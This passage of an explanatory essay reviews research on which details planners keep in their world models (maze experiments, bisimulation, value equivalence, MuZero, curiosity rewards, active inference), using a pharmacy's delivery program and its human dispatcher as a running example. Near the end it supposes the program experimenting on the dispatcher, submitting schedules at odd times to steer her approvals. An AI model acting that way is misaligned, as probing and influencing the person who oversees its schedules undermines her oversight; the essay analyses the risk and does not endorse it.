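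Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes in which people moved a dot around seven obstacles to a goal. The score drops by one point for each step and each obstacle represented. Suppose someone who ignores obstacle A takes 20 steps, and someone who allows for it takes 12. Representing nothing scores −20, while representing A scores −12 − 1 = −13. Adding obstacle B, which sits in a corner and doesn't affect the route, lowers the score to −14, so the best construal contains only A.

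In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should represent. A stricter test used mazes containing obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared once people started moving, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 of them saw pairs of obstacles and had to say which in each pair had been in the maze. The theory predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

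People might remember some obstacles better just because of where they are. To check this, Ho and colleagues had new participants look at the same mazes for as long as the original participants had, but without planning a route. Other new participants followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an original participant's path. The theory still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what both new groups remembered, so planning itself seems to have affected what the planners noticed.

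In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path a person took explained more of the awareness ratings than the theory did. In the stricter recall test, the theory explained more than any of the ten alternatives. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, solving mazes they had never seen, so narrowing attention in this way doesn't require expertise.

### Building the model while planning

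Ho and colleagues' program found the best construal by planning with every possible set of obstacles, which is 2⁷ = 128 sets for seven obstacles. They don't suggest that people do this. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) note that this method has the same drawback as Icard and Goodman's submodels, because scoring a simplification exactly requires the full scene.

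An alternative account is that people build the model as they go. A person imagines moving along a promising route and checks each step against the maze in front of them. When an obstacle blocks the next step, they add it to their model and plan again from there. They gradually forget obstacles they haven't needed for a while.

Chen and colleagues compared the two theories using Ho's data. In two experiments, people had to move a mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated more strongly with which obstacles people looked at (0.88 and 0.95) than those of value-guided construal did (0.65 and 0.74). On a memory test, the two models' correlations were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

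A further experiment distinguished the just-in-time model from value-guided construal more sharply. People predicted which of five bins a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles that had no effect on which bin it reached. Other obstacles could change the bin, but the ball had only about an even chance of hitting them. The just-in-time model predicts that people will remember the first kind better, and value-guided construal predicts the second. People remembered the first kind better, and their memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and −0.65 with value-guided construal.

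So people seem to represent what their imagined path runs into, even when it makes no difference to the outcome. If their imagined path never comes near an obstacle, they can overlook it, even when it would have changed their choice. A delivery program that worked this way would have no fixed list of topics. It would add the dispatcher to its model when she would refuse a schedule it was considering, provided it could foresee the refusal.

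People's attention also depends on the layout of a scene, so they notice some things that are irrelevant to the task. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that people were more aware of irrelevant obstacles when these were close to relevant ones. The researchers improved value-guided construal's predictions by averaging them over nearby obstacles, as if attention were a spotlight about three squares wide.

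### Keeping a simplification too long

People can also keep using a simplification after it stops being useful. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) reports two maze experiments on this, with 377 and 294 adults. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho explains that the mazes contained notched blocks. At first the notches were of little use, and people sensibly treated each block as solid. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people tended to keep ignoring them.

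The researchers' explanation is that it takes effort both to represent details and to switch from one simplification to another. Ho compares switching to changing languages. If switching takes effort, it can be reasonable to keep an old simplification for a while, even though some routes will be longer than necessary. An experienced planner may therefore know that a shortcut is possible and still not consider it.

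### Inferring what a driver ignored

We can't directly observe what a driver has left out of her model, but we may be able to infer it from her driving. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extend value-guided construal with biases, such as a tendency to overlook ice, and then estimate a driver's biases from her actions.

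In the simplest test, a simulated car crosses a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. In one scene, a driver who considers everything avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

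*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual way to infer goals from behaviour, assumes that the person being observed has a complete and accurate picture of the situation. If a driver crosses ice because she overlooked it, the method can explain her route only by inferring that she likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on a simulated driver who overlooked ice. The resulting model drove more erratically than she did and mostly avoided an icy patch that she often crossed.

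Their own method recovered biases about ice and cones well from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. It did less well with parked cars, because hitting one carries such a heavy penalty that drivers had a strong reason to consider them whatever their bias, so the bias affected their driving less. Using ten real traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, the researchers could then estimate a simulated driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving, but they haven't yet tested the method on human drivers.

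The pharmacy could use a similar method to check whether its program takes the dispatcher into account. It would compare the program's schedules with those of two other planners, one that models her and one that doesn't. This would work only if the two planners behaved differently, and only if someone had thought to test for the dispatcher.

### Whether machines have the same limits

People benefit greatly from leaving things out because they can hold only a few items in working memory, whereas a computer can store thousands of obstacles. In Ho's formula, this means the computer has a smaller penalty for each obstacle it represents, and lowering that penalty never makes the best model smaller. Chen and colleagues compared several strategies on 40 random mazes, varying the penalties for representing objects and for computation. The just-in-time strategy did best in most cases. But when the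 penalty for representing objects was low and the penalty for computation was high, it was best to include every object from the start, presumably because this avoids planning again each time an obstacle turns up. Some machines may well face those conditions. Others will still have to leave things out to save computation, but not necessarily the same things as people.

Einstellung probably has less to do with the size of memory. The chess players could see the whole position and had as much time as they wanted, but they stopped after a few seconds because they already had a mate. A program that checks every three-move line before any five-move line will find the shorter mate, however familiar the longer one is. A program that relies on learned habits might miss a shorter solution, because nothing prompts it to search for another route while the familiar one still gets the orders delivered.

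These experiments also provide little evidence on whether expertise limits a planner's attention to one domain, because everything relevant was on the board or in the maze. The grandmasters who found the shorter mate were still thinking only about chess. At work, people with equally limited working memory routinely keep track of their colleagues as well as their tasks. Someone who had planned the pharmacy's routes by hand for a year would probably know what time of day the dispatcher was too busy to check them.

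## What reinforcement learning keeps in a planner's model

People plan with simplified models partly because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act from rewards, researchers have worked out which simplifications would not worsen a planner's performance, however much memory it had. They have also proved that a planner that has enough different goals, or must cope with enough changes in conditions, can simplify its model very little.

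A reinforcement learner follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and improves it as rewards come in. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. To estimate values, it can repeat the *Bellman update*, which adds the reward it expects now to the estimated value of the state it expects next:

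(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ].

Here v gives the current estimates, the policy π selects the action a, the world model predicts the next state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose one of the pharmacy's vans takes a diversion that is equally likely to end north or south of the town. The van makes one on-time delivery on the way, and the current estimates are six more from the north or two more from the south. With γ = 0.9, the updated value is 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 6 + ½ × 2) = 4.6.

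### When two states can count as one

A planner can merge two states if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. This rule is called *bisimulation*, and *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes it as a classic way to simplify without losing anything. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a planner that tracks where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper.

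The pharmacy's program earns a point for each on-time order and loses a little for driving. Two states may differ only in whether the hold of van 2 is cool or warm. Delivering order 17 earns a point in both. Driving to the next street loses the same amount in both, and the resulting states again differ only in the hold's temperature. The planner can therefore merge all such pairs and leave the temperature out of its model. Doing this for six vans divides the number of states by 2⁶ = 64.

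Now suppose the pharmacy deducts two points whenever insulin arrives warm. If order 17 is insulin, delivering it earns 1 point from a cool hold and −1 from a warm one, so the model must now distinguish the two states. It must also distinguish them when the van is still ten minutes away, because temperature doesn't affect the immediate reward there but driving on leads to states the model has to keep separate. Other variables may have to return to the model too. If a worn door seal lets the hold warm up, the program now needs to represent the seal, although the reward doesn't depend on it directly.

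Even under the original reward, the model would have to include the dispatcher's approval, because it determines whether the van leaves the depot when instructed. If she approves fewer schedules when she is busy, the model must also include her workload. Bisimulation keeps any variable that affects future rewards, even if the pharmacy doesn't consider it part of the task.

Two states are rarely exactly alike in this sense. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a looser version by Dean and Givan, which groups states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most a small amount ε. The program could then ignore the temperature of the hold even if cooling used slightly more fuel.

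### Models that only have to get the values right

Bisimulation still requires correct predictions about the merged states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relax this too. In the Bellman update, a prediction about the next state matters only through that state's value. They therefore call two models *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if

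T_π v = T̃_π v

for every policy π and function v in those sets, where T uses one model and T̃ the other.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about the world. Suppose the program estimates four more on-time deliveries for a van in the town centre. A model in which the diversion always leads to the centre gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, the correct value, although the van never goes there. Any model that assigns north and south the same probability q, and the centre the remaining 1 − 2q, also gives 4.6.

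Most of these models fail if they must also predict how long the drive back to the depot will take. If the drive takes 30 minutes from the north or south and 10 from the centre, the true average is 30 minutes, while the models predict 10 + 40q. These are equal only when q = ½, which is the true model.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. A world with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound under which serving 50 functions and four policies that never choose the same action in the same state leaves at most 20,000 of those numbers undetermined. Serving 100 functions with the same policies leaves none. The functions must be linearly independent, because a weighted sum of functions the model already serves adds no requirement. The only model that serves every policy and every function is the true environment.

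Grimm and colleagues see the value equivalence principle as a way to make good use of a small model. They prove that the model with the best fit to the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size would be.

The limit depends on requiring the model to serve functions that have nothing to do with the planner's reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give every possible policy its correct long-run value under the actual reward. Many different models can still meet this requirement. If the temperature of the hold never affects the reward, a model can wrongly predict that the hold will freeze or boil and still qualify. The best policy according to any of these models is also the best policy in the real environment.

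A planner with one fixed reward can therefore perform its task perfectly without modeling some parts of the world. Under the pharmacy's original reward, it could ignore the temperature of the hold but would still need to model the dispatcher's approval, because a policy's value depends on whether its schedules run.

### MuZero and its successors

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known planner of this kind and came before the definition. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One part of the program turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a collection of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and which moves look promising. MuZero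 then searches through imagined sequences of moves, running 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

MuZero learned to predict only rewards, values and good moves. Its hidden state didn't have to match the real board or contain enough information to reconstruct it. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go it played as well as a program with a perfect model, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

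Extra search helped much less in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies, which limited how much planning could improve its play. The search partly makes up for this by favouring moves the program already rates highly, where the model is more accurate. So a model built around values can be good enough for the program's usual behaviour but unreliable for anything else.

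Later planners have often added other predictions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a successor, EfficientZero, also learns to predict its own next hidden state. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses both a predicted value and a compressed prediction of future states. *VPFlow* (2026) stays closer to value equivalence. Its planner has to reach a given goal, and a predicted state counts as correct if it has the right value for that goal, even if the state itself is wrong.

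Zhu notes that researchers now use "world model" for many kinds of system, including ones that generate video. Training a model to predict video from the vans' cameras would favour representing the vans' colour, while training it only to predict the value of deliveries would not. The second model would be narrower, but its hidden state has no labels, so the pharmacy couldn't tell just by inspecting it whether the model represented the dispatcher.

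### What changing conditions require

Other theorems show when a planner can't get by with a narrow model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider a planner that must keep making good decisions when someone interferes with its environment. The planner knows what has changed but has no chance to practise. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with uncertain effects. To decide well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

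Richens and Everitt prove that if a planner chooses optimally under every such change, its choices determine the whole network of causes behind its score, including causes it can't observe. If its choices are only slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate network, which may lack the weakest links.

The proof uses the points where the planner's best choice switches. In the earlier choice between route A, over the bridge, and route B, around it, B becomes better once the chance of closure exceeds one third. Suppose an experimenter announces that she will close the bridge with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the planner switches to route B at q = 1/6, the natural chance of closure p must satisfy 1/6 + (5/6)p = 1/3, so p is 0.2. By combining the results of many such interventions, an observer can work out the rest of the network.

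There are rare exceptions. For example, the program wouldn't need to model road works that made driving times less predictable without changing the average, if its score depended only on that average. The theorem also assumes that the planner's decisions don't change its environment, which is truer of medical diagnosis than of sending out vans. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change the environment.

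### What many goals require

The theorem of Richens and colleagues, illustrated earlier with bets about the bridge, covers changing goals in an environment with fixed rules. The longer the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurate its model must be.

The agent's model can still miss rare events. Suppose the bridge closes 1% of the time, the agent can handle chains of 51 subgoals, and its success rate is within 10% of the best possible. The bound then allows an error of about two percentage points, so the agent might behave as if the bridge never closed, or as if it closed 3% of the time.

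Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered models with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

To prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need such a model, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals, whatever the probability of a given transition. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that this well-known theorem would count even a policy that does the same thing in every state as a model.

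Cifuentes proves a weaker guarantee for agents that act partly at random. When the true probability is one half, chains of 51 subgoals and a 10% shortfall guarantee an error of at most 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that never randomizes. At a 50% shortfall, the proof gives no information, because the agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin.

Surprisingly, Cifuentes's result for partly hidden worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, the agent wouldn't always need to know the world behind them. For example, a delivery program whose only goal was for the map to show every van at its destination could ignore any difference between the map and the town.

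Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs fewer skills than the original theorem assumed. It is enough for the agent to choose well between two simple sequences, such as one success or five failures in a row.

### Why a narrow task permits a narrow model

The two groups of results are compatible because they assume different demands on the planner. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) explains the connection with a maze that has a single goal. The value of a position depends only on its distance from the goal. With γ = 0.9, every position three steps away has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the values don't reveal which of these positions a move leads to. A second goal elsewhere in the maze would distinguish many of them.

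Letcher and colleagues prove that when actions have uncertain results, as many goals as there are states are generally enough to determine every transition probability. If each action can lead to at most N states, 2N − 1 goals are generally enough. In a finite world without chance, one goal is generally enough, because almost any reward chosen at random makes every state distinguishable from the others. The pharmacy's original reward is an exception because it gives warm and cool holds the same value.

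So a program with one fixed, narrow reward can manage with a narrow model, as long as conditions don't change much. If the pharmacy also wanted it to keep medicines cool and find cover for sick drivers, each new goal could require variables that the model had dropped under the old reward. A general-purpose assistant that planned deliveries as one of many jobs could leave out much less.

A narrow reward can still produce a broad model. In one experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals that all concerned the position of the fingertip. From the agents' value estimates, the researchers extracted a model that also predicted how fast the joints would move. New policies trained entirely inside this model were almost optimal at reaching a target speed, which had never been a goal. In a similar test with a car on a hill, agents with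 position goals and agents with speed goals learned nearly identical models.

This is weaker evidence of unnecessary modelling than it may seem, because a joint's speed determines where the fingertip goes next. Bisimulation would keep the speed too. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to learn about everything those variables depend on. For deliveries, that could well include the dispatcher's workload. But the extraction method needs the agent's value estimates, and the researchers haven't tested it on very large environments or extended it to partly hidden ones.

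Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any imperfect agent of a common type will fall far short of the best possible success rate on some sufficiently long goal, because small shortfalls at each step compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each step is only about 37% as likely to complete a hundred steps. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. A web agent may need accurate predictions about logging in and submitting an order but still succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never uses.

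Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average. These agents must have the knowledge their tasks test, but no theorem can show that they must distinguish between situations when the difference never affects whether they achieve a goal.

### The variables the theorems take as given

These theorems all start with a set of variables or states that describes the environment. Richens and Everitt assume that the set includes every common cause of the variables in it, and they do not consider changes that would add variables. Richens and colleagues assume a finite set of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and that every state can be reached from every other. Cifuentes hides part of the state from the agent but still defines the goals in terms of the full set. None of the theorems proves that a planner must model something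 outside the set.

Suppose the pharmacy describes its task using only orders, vans and roads. If the dispatcher approved schedules at random and at a constant rate, the program could treat her decisions as chance delays. It would have to model how often vans failed to leave, but not that a person was responsible. If her decisions depended on her workload, the same instruction to the same van would succeed more often on some mornings than on others, for reasons missing from the description. The theorem of Richens and colleagues wouldn't apply, so it couldn't establish whether the program had to learn about her. The separate argument that pressure to perform would lead the program to add her to its model doesn't depend on these theorems.

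If the pharmacy put her workload and decisions into the description, the theorems would apply to her as they do to the bridge. A program that could achieve a wide enough range of goals involving her decisions would have to model how she makes them. The pharmacy could remove that requirement by giving the program a narrower set of goals, but the theorems wouldn't show that the program hadn't learned to model her decisions anyway.

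## Curiosity and precision in deciding what to model

A planner with a narrow reward can use a narrow model only if it has no other reward. Developers sometimes add a second reward for learning itself, and the planner can then gain by modelling things its task doesn't require.

They do this because a task's own reward can be too rare to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where it earned one point only for reaching the last room. An agent with only this reward never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for curiosity, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

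*Intrinsic motivation* is the general name for rewards that an agent generates from its own experience. The total reward is then

r = r_task + β · r_learning,

where β sets how much learning counts. Unlike the value of information, this reward doesn't depend on a decision the planner has to make. The pharmacy's program already has a reason to check the northern bridge, but none to check a bridge that no van uses. With a reward for learning, it would gain from checking both, as long as it could still get better at predicting them.

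### Surprise, progress and familiarity

The simplest learning reward is the size of the agent's prediction error:

r_learning = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here x is what the agent observes, a is its action, f is its prediction, and φ(x′) is a compressed description of what it observes next. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 48 Atari games. The better of their two main versions scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, losing sent the agent back to a starting position it could already predict, so it learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next, but a delivery town isn't designed to guide an agent in this way.

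In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error and also, in a second paper, rewarding improvement. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write a one-step version of the second idea, now called *learning progress*, as

r_learning = e(s, a | θ_t) − e(s, a | θ_t+1),

where e is the prediction error, θ_t is the model before it trains on an observation, and θ_t+1 is the model afterwards. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues used a measure of the same kind in 2007. Suppose the pharmacy's program predicts when the dispatcher will open a schedule and is wrong by 10 minutes, and training on that morning reduces the error to 7. The first reward is based on the 10 minutes and the second on the 3. If the error later settles at 4 minutes, the first reward continues and the second stops.

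*Random network distillation* measures familiarity instead. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, which a second network f̂ learns to predict. The reward is

r_learning = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but f̂ predicts them badly for observations unlike any it has trained on, so a large error indicates novelty. The researchers tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

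### The noisy television

A well-known flaw of rewarding prediction error is that an agent can earn reward indefinitely by watching random static on a television, because it can never learn to predict the picture. Burda and colleagues tested this in their maze by adding a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that the curiosity reward continues even though watching the television adds nothing to the value of information.

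Bhaskara and Wang measured the effect on a grid of 900 cells, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's picture never changes. In the other half, the pixels change at random on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side, next to the boundary, and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the average error, over five runs, of its final predictions for the half it could learn.

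| What the agent earned reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visiting cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
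| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Guessing "half black, half white" for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error had therefore learned essentially nothing about the predictable half.

Random network distillation should avoid this trap, according to its inventors, because the numbers it predicts are fully determined by the observation. It avoided the trap only when its input was the agent's position. When its input was the picture, each burst of static was a new picture, so the static presumably never became familiar.

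One-step learning progress kept the agent from getting stuck on the static but still did worse than random moves, because a single noisy observation is a poor guide to whether the model has improved. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain however long the agent practises, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. It is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn what will happen next. The critic came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model was accurate. However, the grid is tiny, and random moves do unusually well there because it has no obstacles.

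In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also use a second network, which estimates how large the error was before the last round of training. They tested their agent on a simulated car in a valley, adding an action that replaced the car's observations with noise. The noise reduced the share of situations their agent explored from 76.5% to 67.0%, and the share for random network distillation from 45.5% to 28.0%. An agent rewarded for disagreement among several models explored more than theirs without noise (91.2%) but less with it (61.0%).

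Rewarding information directly is safer in theory. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a display of random digits and colours whose workings it already knows. The paper proves that an agent maximizing a reward for surprise chooses the display, as does one maximizing a reward for rare observations over 64 steps or more. A reward for reducing uncertainty about the machine favours the inspection, as long as later rewards count for less.

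Even rewards based on changes in belief can favour learning less. In another of their examples, an agent can learn four hidden facts at once, or three of them one at a time. Two rewards that measure how far the agent's beliefs move favour the second option, because several small movements can add up to more than one large one.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, the theory built on reducing prediction errors, makes curiosity part of every choice. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, give each course of action u an *expected free energy*, which in outline is

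G(u) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln P(o | c)].

The second term covers preferred outcomes. The theory represents preferences c as probabilities, so an outcome o the agent wants is one it expects. The agent favours actions with low G, those that teach it a lot or are likely to give it what it wants.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be at home or at her daughter's, and a driver can phone first or go straight to one address. On the scale of ln P(o | c), a delivery is worth 2, a wasted trip −6, and having no result yet 0. Friston and colleagues use these values for right, wrong and missing answers in a different task. Either action reveals where the patient is, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both actions:

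| | Information gained | Preferred outcomes | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone first | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Go to one address | 0.69 | ½ × 2 + ½ × (−6) = −2 | 1.31 |

The driver should phone. Once she is more than 75% sure of the address, going straight there has the lower G. Simulated agents in a maze behave similarly. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the agent first visits a cue that carries no reward but reveals where the reward is. In *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, an agent that repeats the same choice over many trials eventually stops visiting the cue.

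A planner whose only goal was the delivery would also phone, since the call improves its next decision. Minimizing expected free energy leads to different behaviour when a fact affects no decision. In Friston and colleagues' task, an agent looks at three coloured balls one at a time and has to name the right colour. A red ball in the centre means the answer is the colour of the ball on the left. One simulated agent worked out the answer and kept giving it, but it also looked at the ball on the right, which no longer mattered. Looking carried no penalty in that task, but under the formula an agent would give up as much as 0.69 nats of preferred outcomes to settle an irrelevant yes-or-no question.

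### Reducing the model

Friston and colleagues then had the agent discover the rule from a list of 81 candidates. It starts with an average of all 81 and counts which combinations of balls and answers are correct. It uses these counts to calculate how well each candidate explains the evidence without fitting 81 separate models, a shortcut called *Bayesian model reduction*. It chooses actions partly to tell the remaining candidates apart. When the odds for one rule pass e¹⁶, or about 9 million to one, the agent adopts that rule and drops the others.

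Seeking information about the rules and their details reduced the average number of trials needed to find the right rule from 28.5 to 19.4. The threshold wasn't foolproof, since in one of 64 games the agent adopted a wrong rule on its sixth trial.

Here, curiosity eventually leads to a smaller model. Once the agent has chosen a rule, it has little left to learn about it, and a designer can suppress further exploration by making the agent treat the rule as certain. But the candidate rules all came from variables the designers had listed, so the pharmacy would have to list the dispatcher's approval before a program of this kind could work out whether it mattered.

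### How precision shuts variables out

A planner must also decide how much to trust what it observes. *Precision weighting* gives each signal a gain, or weight, according to its estimated reliability. In the simplest case, precision π is one divided by the variance of a signal's errors, and the planner updates its estimate m after a report x as follows:

m_new = m + w(x − m), where w = π_signal / (π_signal + π_prior).

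Suppose the program expects a trip to take 30 minutes, give or take 5, and the traffic feed reports 50. If the feed is typically wrong by 5 minutes, w is one half and the new estimate is 40 minutes. If the feed is typically wrong by 20 minutes, w is about 0.06 and the estimate rises only to 31.2. As w approaches zero, the feed's reports have almost no effect on the estimate, although the program still receives them.

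Low precision is the right response to a television showing static, but it can also make the program ignore something important. If the program has learned to give the dispatcher's messages almost no weight, a message that she is too busy to approve anything will hardly change its plans. The mistake could last unless the program keeps checking how well the messages would have predicted her decisions. If it finds that they predict her rejections, their weight will rise and her workload will start to affect its schedules.

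Active inference applies precision to choices as well. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* describes a number, γ, that represents the agent's confidence in its beliefs about what it will do. The driver's two options differ by 2 in expected free energy, so she would phone 88% of the time when γ is 1, but only 62% when it is 0.25.

### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith presses the objection that if organisms act to avoid surprise, they should find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes and answers him. The usual reply is that surprise is relative to an organism's model of the world. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution and experience give animals prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, and most animals would find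 being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not.

The reply works, but it invites another common criticism, that the framework fits nearly any behaviour. It can explain a person leaving the room by saying she expected light, or staying by saying she expected darkness. If we choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour, we haven't predicted anything. The three-ball simulations avoid this problem because the researchers fixed the preferences beforehand, so the agent could have failed. The simulations show that the method can work in a program, but not that brains use it.

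The dark room problem shows that a drive to reduce surprise doesn't by itself confine a program to a narrow model or push it towards a broad one. The program could make its predictions more accurate either by learning about the dispatcher or by sending the same schedule every day.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Much recent work on language models rewards variety in what the model writes. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, and caps it at a fraction of the task reward. *Count Counts* (2025) filters and scales a count-based bonus so that it can't outweigh the reward for correct answers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures variety from the model's internal activity, because methods such as random network distillation need extra networks that are awkward to train at this scale.

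Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber (2026), argue in the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that a bonus for unusual output isn't curiosity. A curious agent studying a new material would predict the result of each possible experiment, run the one likely to teach it most, revise its hypotheses and keep what it learned. They find that few language-model agents do all this. One exception is WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about how its environment responds and chooses actions that test them. AutoDiscovery picks its own questions, but only within datasets that people supply.

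This dispute is partly about a word, but the difference matters to the pharmacy. A bonus for better predictions of its surroundings gives a language model a reason to find out how the dispatcher behaves, but a bonus for unusual wording doesn't.

It is unclear how much such bonuses help agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained one agent only to answer questions correctly from documents it looked up. A second agent also earned a small bonus for finding a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The first agent's abilities expanded more, but a hardware conflict stopped the second agent's training at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison is weak.

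### What a curious delivery program would study

If the pharmacy rewarded its program for learning progress, the program would soon learn the colour of every van and then get no more reward from it. It would also learn to ignore static on the drivers' radios. It would probably spend longer modelling the dispatcher, because her decisions follow a pattern that takes many mornings to learn.

The program would also have a reason to experiment on her, for example by submitting schedules at odd times to see which ones she changed. It would then be acting to influence her decisions, much as the agent in the maze changed the television's channel, so she would be in its steering scope as well as its model scope. An early remedy for the noisy television was to reward surprise only about things the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*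 (2021) explains that this fails when the agent can change the channel with a remote control. In the pharmacy, the same remedy would tend to exclude the weather but keep the dispatcher.

A reward for progress fades once the agent has nothing left to learn, but it can return. When Hou and colleagues' agent played Montezuma's Revenge, its learning reward gradually declined, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a new part of the game. A new dispatcher might also make the reward rise again. The pharmacy could also reduce β over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent has learned its surroundings, because any bonus changes the task the agent is optimizing. The program would still keep what it had learned about the dispatcher after the bonus ended.

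The pharmacy has little need for such a bonus. Burda and colleagues note that curiosity generally shouldn't help when the task provides frequent rewards, and a delivery program gets results every morning. Without the bonus, the program would have no reason to study bridges that no van uses, but the dispatcher's decisions would still affect its deliveries.

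## Whether optimization widens a planner's model whenever widening pays

A program trained only to deliver on time might come to model the dispatcher without any reward for curiosity, because her decisions affect the deliveries every morning. The general argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training keeps the relevance judgments that lead to better results.
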